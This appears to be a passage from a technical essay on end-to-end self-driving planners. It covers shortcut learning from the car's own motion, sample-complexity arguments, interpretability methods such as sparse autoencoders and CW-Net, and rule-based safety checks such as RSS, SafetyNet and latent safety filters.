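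The choice of vision network therefore mattered more when there were no labels. As a control, Zhang, Tian and colleagues repeated the test with a vision network that had random weights. TransFuser's score fell to 82.0, so the gains came from what the vision networks had learned, not from the extra loss. Another planner, trained without perception labels, reached 92.3.

### When the car's own motion is enough

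A planner can have a low loss and still make little use of the scene. AD-MLP once matched the best path errors on nuScenes without using any sensor data. A car travelling straight at 10 m/s will usually be about 30 m further on in three seconds, so its current motion is often enough to predict its position.

A planner can predict even braking for a cyclist without seeing the cyclist, much like the stops at stop signs in ChauffeurNet's recordings. If the planner receives the car's deceleration as input, it can match the rest of the recorded path once the human driver has begun to brake. Little consistent error then remains to train the encoder to recognise cyclists.

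*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examines this shortcut in planners tested on nuScenes. It also introduces BEV-Planner, a simple camera-based planner that trains without perception labels. In the comparison by Li, Fan and colleagues, BEV-Planner had an average path error of 0.55 m, against 0.72 m for VAD and 1.03 m for UniAD. A low path error on nuScenes is therefore poor evidence that elaborate perception has produced a better latent. BEV-Planner did use images, though, so the result doesn't show that a planner needs only the car's motion.

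NAVSIM leaves out many of the simple scenes, which makes the shortcut less effective. On this benchmark, a network without sensor data scores about 12 points below a LAW model trained on the path alone.

A planner with engineered inputs can still learn shortcuts. Zhang, Xia and colleagues found that LAP, which takes a list of named objects as input, could base its decisions entirely on the current states of nearby vehicles. They tried to correct this by giving the navigation route more influence.

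### Does end-to-end training need too much data?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argued in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* that end-to-end training can need exponentially more examples than training a modular system. Both worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance systems. They considered driving at very low failure rates, and much of their argument concerns checking a system as well as training it.

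Let ε be the acceptable probability of failure on one example. If a system fails at twice that rate, engineers must test about 1/(2ε) examples before they can expect to see one failure. With far fewer examples, they can't distinguish the system from an acceptable one. An end-to-end planner therefore needs at least on the order of 1/ε examples for validation, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training to need several orders of magnitude more.

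A modular system offers a way around this if an accident requires several unlikely events to happen together. For example, the camera might miss a vehicle, the radar might miss it too, and the vehicle might be in a dangerous position. Call these events z₁ to z_T. If earlier events make each one at most c times more likely than usual, then

P(accident) ≤ c^T × P(z₁) × … × P(z_T)

For three events, each with a probability of one in a million, and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Testing that rate directly would take on the order of 10¹⁸ examples. By the paper's formula, about 16 million examples without any of the three events would establish the individual probabilities with 95% confidence. Each additional event multiplies the data needed for a direct test by a million but hardly changes the data needed for separate tests.

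This depends on c being small. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that vehicles in dangerous positions are close and therefore easier to detect. The cyclist behind the van is a counterexample, since the van both hides the cyclist and makes the situation dangerous. Sensors can also fail for a shared reason. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one vehicle in a million. If their errors are independent, both miss the same vehicle once in 10¹² cases. If one in ten camera misses coincides with a radar miss, the rate is one in 10⁷, or 100,000 times higher. Engineers would have to look for rare joint failures to rule out such a link from data alone, which the method was meant to avoid.

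The argument also assumes that the system almost never fails while all its modules work. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a bursting tyre as an example of such a failure. But PlanT 2.0's collisions with a fence that its agent map couldn't represent were also failures of this kind, and separate module tests can't measure how often such failures happen.

Later theory studied a simpler problem, in which a model repeats one kind of step T times. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) proved that when the model is trained only on final answers, the number of examples it needs grows at most in proportion to T. When every step is labeled, the number doesn't depend on T, according to *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026).

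*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) explains that, for some problems, training on final answers cannot avoid this proportional growth and can also be computationally hard. The 2025 paper constructs an opposite case, in which learning the final answer takes no examples but learning the individual step takes many. These results concern step-by-step reasoning, not driving. They support the view that intermediate labels can save data, but the extra data needed without them grows in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially.

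Recent planners weaken the training part of the 2016 argument, because an encoder no longer has to learn everything about the visual world from examples of driving paths. After pretraining on unlabelled video and training on about 103,000 NAVSIM scenes, ReDrive reached a PDMS of 91.0 without object or lane labels.

Pretraining does not reduce the number of examples needed to validate a very low failure rate. NAVSIM's test set has about 12,000 four-second scenes, or roughly 13 hours of driving. ReDrive's collision score of 99.1 means that it caused a collision in at least 0.9% of the scenes, or more than 100. Even if a planner had no collisions in the whole set, the 2016 formula would only put its collision rate below about one in 1,000 scenes, with 95% confidence.

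## Can an engineer tell why the car did what it did?

Suppose the car brakes as the cyclist comes out from behind the van. An engineer reviewing the recording will want to know whether the software detected the cyclist, whether that detection made the planner brake, and whether the planner will also brake for the next cyclist. Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. The log may show a correct box around the cyclist even though the planner braked because of the van, and a planner that braked for this cyclist might not brake for a faster one.

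With an agent map, the engineer can check whether the car detected the cyclist by reading the cyclist's row. A learned latent has no such row, so the engineer needs an extra tool to check this. Finding out what caused the decision takes an experiment in both cases.

### Deleting the cyclist

On an agent map the experiment is short. The engineer deletes one row, runs the planner again on the otherwise identical scene, and compares the two paths. An invented planner might give these results:

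| Change to the agent map | Planned speed after 2 s (m/s) | Distance covered in 2 s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 14 |
| Van deleted | 4 | 14 |
| Cyclist deleted | 10 | 20 |

With the full map, the planner brakes at 3 m/s², and the car is still about 5 m short of the bicycle when the bicycle clears the car's path. The planner brakes this way unless the cyclist is removed from the map, so the cyclist caused the braking. Bansal and colleagues ran similar tests by removing stop signs from simulated scenes, and Chen and colleagues did so by removing one road user at a time.

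The test can mislead if two things would each be enough to make the car brake. If there were also a red light just beyond the cyclist, deleting either one would leave the plan unchanged, and the engineer might conclude that neither mattered. Deleting objects in pairs solves this, but a scene with ten objects has 45 pairs to test.

Deleting an object can also rule out one explanation without supplying another. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) studied a neural planner from the self-driving company Motional that took a readable list of objects as input. The test car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and its operator assumed the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped when the researchers removed the cone.

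A neural planner has no hand-written rule that engineers can look up to see why the car stopped, even if its input is readable. Deleting a row from the agent map can show that the row affected the path, but not how the network used it or what the planner would do with slightly different numbers. Engineers can easily test other numbers, though. They can rerun the scene with the cyclist at 50 speeds and 50 positions to find where the planner no longer brakes, without understanding how the network works.

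### Heat maps of attention

Engineers often inspect a network by drawing its attention weights over the scene as a heat map. An attention layer gives each location in the scene a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and multiplies the features at each location by its weight. If the car brakes and most of the weight is on a cyclist, the cyclist is a plausible reason for the braking.

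In practice, attention weight often spreads over much of the scene. *Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) added attention to ChauffeurNet, a Waymo planner that takes top-down images as input. The heat maps of attention were "vague and verbose", and the planner became less accurate. Kim and Bansal then made the network compress the weighted features into a single vector, which left little room for irrelevant detail. They gave the planner separate, unrestricted access to information that compresses badly, such as the lane layout. The heat maps narrowed to a few specific vehicles, and the planner became slightly more accurate than the original ChauffeurNet.

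However, the heat map doesn't cover what the planner takes from the unrestricted branch, so it can fail to show that a decision depended on the lanes. The method also works best on input that engineers could already read, because it needs input they can divide into layers. Kim and Bansal consider such a division infeasible for camera images, where the road and the vehicles on it share neighbouring pixels.

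A heat map also shows only where the information came from. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) describe several ways these maps can mislead. Part of a network may respond to lighting or weather, which has no location. Another part may highlight everything except the object it responds to. In one planner they studied, the image network's structure tended to produce a bright area in the middle of the picture, which could hide the real signal.

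### Why a correct picture may not be the reason

An auxiliary decoder draws boxes and lanes, which are much easier to read than a heat map. If it draws the cyclist in the right place, the latent must contain enough information to locate the cyclist, but the planning head may use other parts of the latent.

Imagine a latent with only two numbers. One, c, is high when there is a cyclist ahead, and the other, d, is the car's current deceleration in m/s². Training has produced these two computations:

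decoder: draw a cyclist if c > 0.5

planner: speed in two seconds = 10 − 2d

With c = 0.9 and d = 3, the screen shows a cyclist and the planned speed is 4 m/s. The planner does not use c and is only continuing a braking manoeuvre that has already begun, although the car appears to be braking for the cyclist. If the cyclist appears while the car is travelling steadily, d is 0 and the planner holds 10 m/s, even though the decoder draws an accurate box around the cyclist ahead.

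Some planners separate the two computations on purpose. In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) describe an NVIDIA planner whose perception, prediction and planning heads work in parallel from one BEV feature grid. They say that no head depends on another, so engineers can switch off the perception and prediction heads while the car drives. This doesn't change the planned path, because the planning head receives nothing from the other two. They also report a speed gain of nearly three times, which they attribute to running the heads in parallel and activating them only when needed.

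The extra heads still matter during training. In open-loop tests on nuScenes, PARA-Drive reduced path error by up to 28.8% and collisions by up to 43.3% compared with earlier planners. Weng and colleagues found that a planner needed training on object motion, occupancy and the road map to reach that level. A planner trained without the mapping network could produce paths that left the lane or the road, often with no change in path error or collision rate. Learning to map lanes therefore improves the plan, even though the lanes displayed during a drive don't affect it.

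The decoded picture and the plan are more closely linked in other designs. The planning heads of UniAD and VAD receive latent queries from the perception heads, so they use some of the same computation that produces the boxes. OccNet, another end-to-end planner, passes the decoded outputs of its perception heads to the planner. An engineer could erase the cyclist from OccNet's decoded occupancy, replan and compare the two plans, just as with an agent map. In PARA-Drive, the same edit would not change the plan. Software that checks decoded boxes against traffic rules may therefore be checking information the planner never used.

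Better perception doesn't reliably come with better planning. *DriveMamba* (2026) reports that a larger image encoder improved perception significantly but closed-loop driving only slightly. Adding layers to the part of the network that handles both perception and planning helped planning most, while perception scores fell a little. The paper suggests that the network had learned to perceive what matters for its own path at the expense of other objects. If so, a decoder's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether the planner has the information it needs.

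### Changing the latent itself

The most direct counterpart to deleting a row is to change an entry in the latent, rerun the planning head and measure how the path moves. In the two-number example, this would expose the fault, because raising c changes only the picture and raising d changes only the speed.

Real latents have hundreds of entries, and a single entry usually responds to several unrelated things. Changing it may add a little cyclist, a little rain and a little left turn at the same time, in a combination that never occurs on a road. Researchers therefore look first for directions in the latent that have one meaning each, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that converts a latent x into a list of features z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

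z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x, k))

x̂ = W_dec z

Training adjusts the two matrices, W_enc and W_dec, to make x̂ as close to x as possible. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative entries to zero. Because the network has to rebuild each latent from at most k features, a feature tends to specialise in one recurring pattern. Nobody defines these patterns in advance, so researchers try to name a feature after training by examining the scenes in which it is strongest.

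Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, applied this to a small planner trained on 250,000 samples of Waymo driving data. The planner receives one front camera image, four seconds of the car's own motion, and the intended route (left, right or straight). It combines these inputs into a vector of 384 numbers, proposes 50 paths and picks the one with the best predicted score. Its average path error over five seconds was 1.40 m, slightly lower than that of three larger published planners.

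The autoencoder's features fell into four groups, each made up of features that tended to be active together. One group was strongest in left turns, one in right turns, one in slow straight driving and one in fast straight driving. When Gagvani and colleagues assigned each scene to its most active group, the group matched the intended route in 98.3% of scenes. The figure was 99.8% for driving straight but 86.4% for right turns.

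The route and the car's motion are both inputs to the planner, so this result shows only that the features recovered information engineers had put into the vector. Gagvani and colleagues checked for this by combining the same images with different routes and motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interaction with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds did not depend on the image.

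To find features that depend on the scene, the researchers used an image editor to make controlled changes to the camera image. When they changed a green light to red, a few features changed sharply and the plan switched from driving on to a full stop. Adding a stop sign shortened the planned path. These edits are a camera-based version of the deletion test, although a flawed edit can change more than intended.

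The researchers then increased individual features directly, leaving the image unchanged, to test whether a feature that responds to a red light also makes the car brake. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the image edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one explains only about 3% of the variation in the other. These results are weak support for treating a feature's name as the reason for a decision.

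As a practical test, Gagvani and colleagues trained a small add-on network, or adapter, to correct the planner's scores using the sparse features. It reduced the error of the selected path by 3.44%, or about 5 cm. But an adapter that used the original vector achieved 80% of that reduction, and one whose encoder was randomly initialised and then trained for the task cut the error by 2.86%. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding an adapter, and the sparse features contributed well under one percentage point. All of these tests were open-loop.

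### Finding a fault and removing it

Motzkus and Bernhard used sparse autoencoders to look for faults in two larger planners, GTRS and iPad. GTRS scores each candidate path separately on criteria such as collisions, progress, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. They inserted the autoencoder just before this scoring step. To measure a feature's influence, they replaced its value with its average over the dataset and recorded how much each score changed.

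Features that were active when the car was behind another one influenced the collision scores, as they should, and more strongly for paths that would have hit the car in front. At least one of them also influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard think the planner had learned that a car close in front often means a queue at a junction. A planner that relies on this might handle a red light well in traffic but badly on an empty road. Removing the rear camera's images left the features in iPad unchanged, so that planner was apparently ignoring the rear camera.

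They then set three features of GTRS to zero, chosen because one had a negative influence on several scores and the other two were closely correlated with it. On NAVSIM, this changed the results as follows:

| Measure (0 to 1) | With autoencoder | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
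| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The planner became safer but slower. The fair comparison is with the original GTRS, which scored 0.524 without an autoencoder, so the net gain was about 0.07. Changing the three features changed the result, which is good evidence that they affect driving. It doesn't show what they represent, and Motzkus and Bernhard don't interpret them.

The autoencoder reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the planner's latent, but losing the other 0.5% was enough to lower the driving score from 0.524 to 0.496. A version with 1,024 features instead of 256 scored higher, at 0.552, but it spread information about the car's speed and route over more features, which made the features harder to interpret. An engineer who chooses the 256-feature version because it is easier to interpret is therefore examining a planner that behaves differently from the one in the car.

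Some scores are also hard to explain because of how engineers defined them. GTRS gives a path full marks for traffic lights when the scene has none, so a high score often means that there was nothing relevant in the scene. Tools that trace a high score back to its causes work poorly in such cases. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest training future planners to score violations instead, so that a high score would correspond to something in the image.

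### Making the planner use named concepts

An explanation is faithful if the reason it gives determined the decision. The tools described so far are applied after training, and the explanations they produce may not be faithful. Kenny and colleagues try to guarantee faithfulness by changing the planner. Their method, CW-Net, inserts a network that converts the planner's latent into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner must base its decision on those concepts. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, from MIT News, reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled scenes and also trained it to copy the original planner's decisions.

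In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), a senior author of the paper and an engineer at Motional, puts the difference in driving performance at less than 1%. He also explains the stops near the cone. CW-Net displayed "approaching stopped vehicle" when the road was empty, which suggested that the planner was reacting to a vehicle that didn't exist, probably because of its training data.

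In another test, with a real cyclist, the car stopped each time, and the safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. CW-Net's output indicated that it was not. The car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner's input had no features for cyclists, and the path the planner chose would have led to a collision. A separate emergency braking system had stopped the car. After learning this, the safety driver became more cautious around cyclists.

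The case also shows that what an engineer learns from removing an object depends on where they remove it. Taking the cyclist off the road would have made the car drive on, which would seem to confirm that the planner was responding to the cyclist. Deleting the cyclist from the agent map and rerunning only the planner would have left the path unchanged and exposed the fault without CW-Net.

Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study in which 120 participants watched real driving situations from Las Vegas. Those given CW-Net's explanations predicted the car's behaviour better. The tests in a real car involved trained safety drivers and a few staged situations, so they are useful as case studies but can't show how often the explanations help. Motional used an older experimental planner with known gaps, so the explanations had more faults to reveal than they might in a finished product.

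The guarantee of faithfulness covers only the planner with CW-Net inside it. The original planner may reach the same decisions for other reasons, because training CW-Net to copy decisions doesn't make it copy the computation behind them. The concept labels can also be wrong. Kenny and colleagues report a precision of 23%, which means that most of the concepts the network marks as present don't match the labels in the data. Even if the planner did act on the number called "close to cyclist", that number may have been high for a reason other than a nearby cyclist.

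### Is a partial explanation enough for debugging?

To find a fault, engineers may need only a suspicion specific enough to test, not a complete or perfectly faithful explanation. If a feature for cars ahead affects the traffic-light score, they can run the planner towards a red light on an empty road and see whether it stops. If the planner doesn't use the rear camera, they can remove the camera or change the training. A false lead wastes some time, but the follow-up test will show that it is false. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that the usual alternative is to collect more data and retrain, guided mainly by guesses, and even a tool that is often wrong could improve on that.

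This is a strong argument for using the tools during development, but a much weaker one for relying on them to approve a car for the road, because approval also depends on faults nobody has found. Motzkus and Bernhard say that assigning a clear meaning to every feature is generally not feasible, so some of what drives the plan remains unexplained even after a careful search. An agent map has the same problem, because engineers can read its contents without knowing how the planner uses them. Engineers could read every object in the Motional planner's list, but the safety driver learned only from a track test that the planner ignored cyclists.

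## Can traffic rules and safe distances be checked?

To check whether a car is keeping a safe distance, software needs the gap to the car in front and the speed of both cars. Checking whether the car is about to run a red light requires the state of the light and the position of the stop line. Traffic rules are written in terms of named quantities like these, so a program can check a rule only if it has the quantities the rule uses. An agent map lists most of them, but a learned latent lists none.

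### A following distance worked out in metres

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. RSS covers hitting a car from behind, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility, and the duty to avoid an accident if the car can do so without causing another.

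The rule about hitting a car from behind assumes a bad case. The car in front brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind takes some time to respond and may still be accelerating during that time, and then it brakes less hard than the car in front. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least

d = v_r t + a t²/2 + (v_r + a t)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the response time, and a is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at a rate of at least b_min, and the front car at a rate of at most b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap needed.

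Suppose the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the front car at 15 m/s. With t = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s²,

d = 10.0 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 14.1 = 54.1 m

Changing one input at a time shows which errors matter most:

| Change | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 54.1 |
| Front car's speed overestimated by 1 m/s | 52.2 |
| Front car's speed underestimated by 1 m/s | 55.9 |
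| Rear car can only brake at 3 m/s² | 73.4 |

If perception overestimates the front car's speed by 1 m/s, the checker accepts a gap that is 1.9 m too short. A wet road that reduces braking to 3 m/s² adds 19 m to the required gap, ten times the effect of the speed error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say the braking values can be changed for rain, ice or snow. But the software must first detect the road's condition, and none of the agent maps described above has a field for it.

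Small errors in position can also matter if they put a vehicle in the wrong lane. In one of their examples, a car travelling at 30 m/s has a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. The car must start braking at 3 m/s² or more if the stopped vehicle is in its lane, but can continue if the stopped vehicle is beside the road. A sideways error of 5 m, about 3% of the distance, is enough to confuse the two cases.

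Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car has the response time t to react. After that, it must brake at b_min or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses. A higher b_max makes this assumption safer but the driving more cautious. With no upper limit on the front car's braking, the rear car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which in the example means a gap of 68 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what a driver may assume about other people.

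### The same rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. If G means "at every moment" and H means "throughout the stated period up to now", the required response to a short gap is

G [ H₀.₅ ₛ (gap < d) → (acceleration ≤ −4 m/s² or speed = 0) ]

Whenever the gap has been shorter than d for the past half-second, the car must be standing still or braking at 4 m/s² or more. A program can test this on a recorded drive or on a path the car has not driven yet.

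Software can also help prove properties of rules written in this form. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates the RSS rules as obligations and permissions, because their logical consequences are hard to derive from the equations of motion in the original RSS paper. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for constructing and checking proofs, to show that the RSS rules for one car following another prevent collisions. The proof carries over to program code generated from the model. It covers the rules and the way cars move, but it can't establish that perception measured the gap correctly.

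### Discarding paths that break a rule

A planner can use rules before it acts by proposing several paths, testing each against every rule, and choosing the best of those that pass. For the cyclist emerging from behind the van, with the car at 10 m/s, the test might look like this:

| Candidate path | Rule broken | Distance covered in 2.6 s (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | Hits the cyclist | – | Discarded |
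| Swerve left around the cyclist | Crosses the centre line | – | Discarded |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | None | 15.9 | Chosen |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | None | 8.3 | Passes, but makes less progress |

PDMS works in a similar way, with a score of zero for hitting a road user or leaving the road.

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) added checks of this kind to a learned planner and tested the combination on public roads. The planner learned from 300 hours of human driving and takes an agent map in list form as input. A separate program, the fallback layer, checks whether the car can physically follow the planned path. It also checks whether the path runs a red light or stop sign, violates right of way, leaves the road or comes too close to the predicted positions of other road users. If the path fails any check, the program generates alternatives that follow the lane, including an emergency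 stop. Of the alternatives that pass every check, the car follows the one closest to the original path.

In closed-loop simulation, the checks had these effects:

| Events per 1,000 miles | Planner alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving too passively | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Collisions fell by 95% and stayed close to zero even with planners trained on less than 50 hours of data. One collision every 217 miles is still a lot, although the count includes passing within 5 cm of something without touching it. The car also became more passive, driving much more slowly than the recorded human driver and falling behind.

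Vitelli and colleagues also describe a failure that their tests did not cover. The fallback layer had no rule about how close the car could get to the edge of its lane. In one simulated scene, the learned planner had brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback path left too little room between the two vehicles.

Over more than 150 miles on San Francisco streets, with safety drivers on board, the fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. The test shows that the system can work in real traffic, but the distance is too short to confirm the reduction in collisions, because at the simulated rate the full system would be expected to have less than one collision in 150 miles.

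### Options for a planner that uses a latent

A planner outputs a path with positions and times, whatever representation it uses internally. Checking that path requires a description of the surroundings in named quantities, but not an understanding of the latent space.

An auxiliary decoder can provide that description. A rule check can use the decoded boxes and lanes even if the planner ignored them, as long as they are correct, because it tests only whether the path is safe. The check guarantees that the path obeys the chosen rules only in the decoded scene. If the encoder failed to record the cyclist, the decoder has little information from which to recover the cyclist. Wang and colleagues' raster-based planner outputs maps of where an expert driver would probably be at each second. They suggest a related arrangement, in which a simple rule-based program could use these maps to propose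 or evaluate paths.

The scene description used for the check can also come from a second perception system that doesn't share the planner's encoder. The guarantee then depends on that system's accuracy, and a fault in the planner's latent can't corrupt the check. This requires more computing power and perhaps more sensors. Companies have developed their own checks on learned planners, including Waymo's validation layer and Wayve's safety map.

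#### A learned cost map

Qiu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PLAN-S*, add a small decoder that turns a BEV feature grid into a map with four named channels. Three show the cost of driving into moving road users, fixed obstacles and areas off the road, and the fourth marks places where the car should prefer to drive. For a planner called WoTE, which chooses among 256 candidate paths, the method averages the combined cost c along each path and adjusts the planner's original score r:

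new score = r + λ log(1 − σ(c))

The function σ converts c into a number between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much the map counts. The added term is a penalty that grows with the cost, but it doesn't disqualify a path. Suppose a path has eight points. Seven have a cost of −3, and the one where the path hits the cyclist has a cost of +5. The average is −2, which gives a penalty of 0.13λ, compared with 0.05λ for a path with a cost of −3 at every point. The colliding path could still be chosen if its original score were slightly higher than the other path's.

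Qiu and colleagues still report useful improvements. In open-loop tests of another planner on nuScenes, the share of paths that collided within three seconds fell from 0.43% to 0.25%. On NAVSIM, WoTE's PDMS rose from 88.3 to 89.1. An engineer can inspect the cost map to see where it discourages the planner from driving, but the method doesn't guarantee that the planner will keep a minimum distance or obey any rule.

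#### A safety filter inside the latent space

A latent safety filter works without named quantities. Engineers label recordings as safe or failed, and a network l learns to give a latent z a negative value if it represents a failure. A second network, V, estimates whether the car can still avoid one:

V(z) = min { l(z), max V(z′) }

The maximum is over the actions the car could take, and z′ is the latent that a world model predicts after each action. According to *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025), a negative V means that failure is inevitable from that state. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s towards a wall 5 m away has not hit anything, so l is positive. But even braking at 8 m/s², it needs 6.25 m to stop, so if it can't steer around the wall, V is negative. The filter allows the planner's action as long as the predicted V stays above a threshold,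 and otherwise replaces it with the safest action it can find.

In *AnySafe* (2025), the user sets the filter's rule by providing an image of a situation to avoid, and the filter treats any latent that is similar enough as a failure. This could help with dangers that are hard to define, but nobody can tell from the similarity threshold whether the car will keep 54 m from the vehicle in front.

Filters that take over completely can make the motion abrupt. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) explains that a barrier function intervenes more gently by limiting how much of the safety margin the system may lose in one step. With a 20% limit, a margin of 10 can fall to 8 and then to 6.4, but never to zero. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested this on a simulated toy car that avoided collisions in 41% of runs without a filter.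 One barrier filter changed the car's actions 45% less than the corresponding filter that takes over completely.

These methods can give formal guarantees if engineers know exactly how the system moves and which states count as failures. In a latent space, neural networks learn both, so a proof would apply to the learned model and might not hold on the road. The model is also reliable only near its training data. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) limited its imagined sequences to 25 steps to keep them from drifting too far from that data.

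In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated toy car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Earlier safety filters, including two designed to adapt when the model is unreliable, let the car collide. One of those two estimated uncertainty from how much several networks disagreed, but the networks all made similar wrong predictions, so the estimate stayed low.

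Cao and Bansal instead compared each predicted latent with the one the encoder produced from the next image. When the difference grew, their filter assumed a worse outcome and steered the car away in time. But the filter can react only after a prediction has been wrong, and they say it provides no formal safety guarantee. Their other tests used robot arms, so the method has no results from road driving.

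The RSS distance is also wrong on a slippery road if b_min keeps its dry-road value. An engineer can fix this by changing b_min in the formula, but correcting a latent filter requires collecting new data and retraining.

### When perception misses the cyclist

If perception fails to detect the cyclist, holding 10 m/s breaks no rule and makes the most progress, so the checker approves the path that hits the cyclist. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a safety-critical miss, in which the sensing system classifies a dangerous situation as safe, so the car doesn't respond.

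This is a serious problem for any checker that shares the planner's perception. SafetyNet's checks use the same detected road users as its planner. Its simulated scenes also came from recorded perception output, so they left out any cyclist that perception had missed. The 95% reduction therefore covers only collisions with things that perception had detected. PLAN-S has a similar weakness on NAVSIM, where it used WoTE's own labelled map of the scene as the training target for its cost map.

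A checker that shares the planner's perception is still useful, because planners also make mistakes about objects that perception has detected. SafetyNet's planner sometimes did not sufficiently account for the size of large vehicles, and the fallback layer prevented a collision with a bus. Motional's planner ignored a cyclist that perception had detected. The checker can also use a lower confidence threshold than the planner, but it would then cause more false braking, which is dangerous at high speed with another car close behind.

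To reduce missed detections, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three sensing systems that use different technologies and decide by majority whether a situation is dangerous. Let p be the probability that one system misses a danger in an hour of driving. If any two systems miss the same danger at most c times as often as they would by chance, then

P(majority misses the danger) ≤ 3cp²

For p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, the bound is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Engineers could test each system on about 10⁵ hours of data, while testing the combined system directly would take about 10⁹ hours. The majority vote also prevents one faulty sensor from making the car brake. But if only the lidar detects the cyclist, the other two systems will outvote it.

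This argument, like Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's for modular systems, depends on c being small, meaning that the sensors seldom make the same error at the same time. The 2017 paper gives some reason to expect this in bad weather, when a camera tends to miss objects while lidar tends to report objects that aren't there. A parked van is a harder case, because it can hide a cyclist from every sensor on the car.

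A rule about hidden space can help because it doesn't require the car to detect the cyclist. Suppose the car must always be able to stop before the point where someone could emerge, with a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 4 m/s². Its maximum speed would then be 7.2 m/s when it is 10 m from that point, and 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) when it is 2 m away. Applying the rule requires an occupancy grid that marks unobserved cells. But the car would slow almost to walking pace beside every parked van. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject such worst-case assumptions because they make driving too defensive. A usable rule has to assume how fast someone might emerge, and it protects the car only as long as that assumption holds.

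### When the rule doesn't fit the situation

In the cyclist example, the rule against crossing the centre line prevented a dangerous swerve, but the same rule would leave the car stuck behind a lorry that had broken down across the lane. Even apparently simple rules need exceptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that always blames the driver whose light is red. This would be wrong if that driver were stuck in the junction and an approaching car with a green light had plenty of room to stop. They therefore treat a green light as giving priority, but not as permission to ignore a car already in the junction.

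Vitelli and colleagues argue that planners based on hand-written rules scale poorly, because engineers have to add or adjust terms for new situations and places. Their criticism applies to rules that choose the whole path and so must balance comfort, safety and progress. They consider it much easier to write a few firm limits, such as avoiding obstacles and staying within what the car can physically do, though even these limits made their car more passive.

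PLAN-S provides a more direct comparison, because Qiu and colleagues also tested a cost designed by hand. It scored slightly higher than the learned cost overall, with a PDMS of 89.4 against 89.1, but the results differed when they grouped the scenes by WoTE's original score:

| WoTE's original score | Scenes | WoTE | With hand-designed cost | With learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 990 | 24.2 | 39.3 | 56.5 |
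| 70 to 90 | 2,961 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 83.6 |
| 90 or more | 8,196 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 94.6 |

They suggest that a fixed rule applies the same penalties everywhere, while a learned cost can adapt to difficult combinations such as a narrow road with several moving vehicles. This is plausible, but they chose difficult scenes in which WoTE had done badly, which favours the learned cost. Any method that often chose a different path was likely to gain in those scenes and lose where WoTE was already nearly perfect.

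The size of the gap is also uncertain. With the hand-designed cost, the planner stayed on the road in 41.4% of the difficult scenes and had an average progress score of 0.13. Given those figures, the average PDMS can be at most about 30, but the reported average is 39.3. The sub-scores still favour the learned cost in these scenes, so the result is modest evidence that fixed penalties cope less well with unusual situations.

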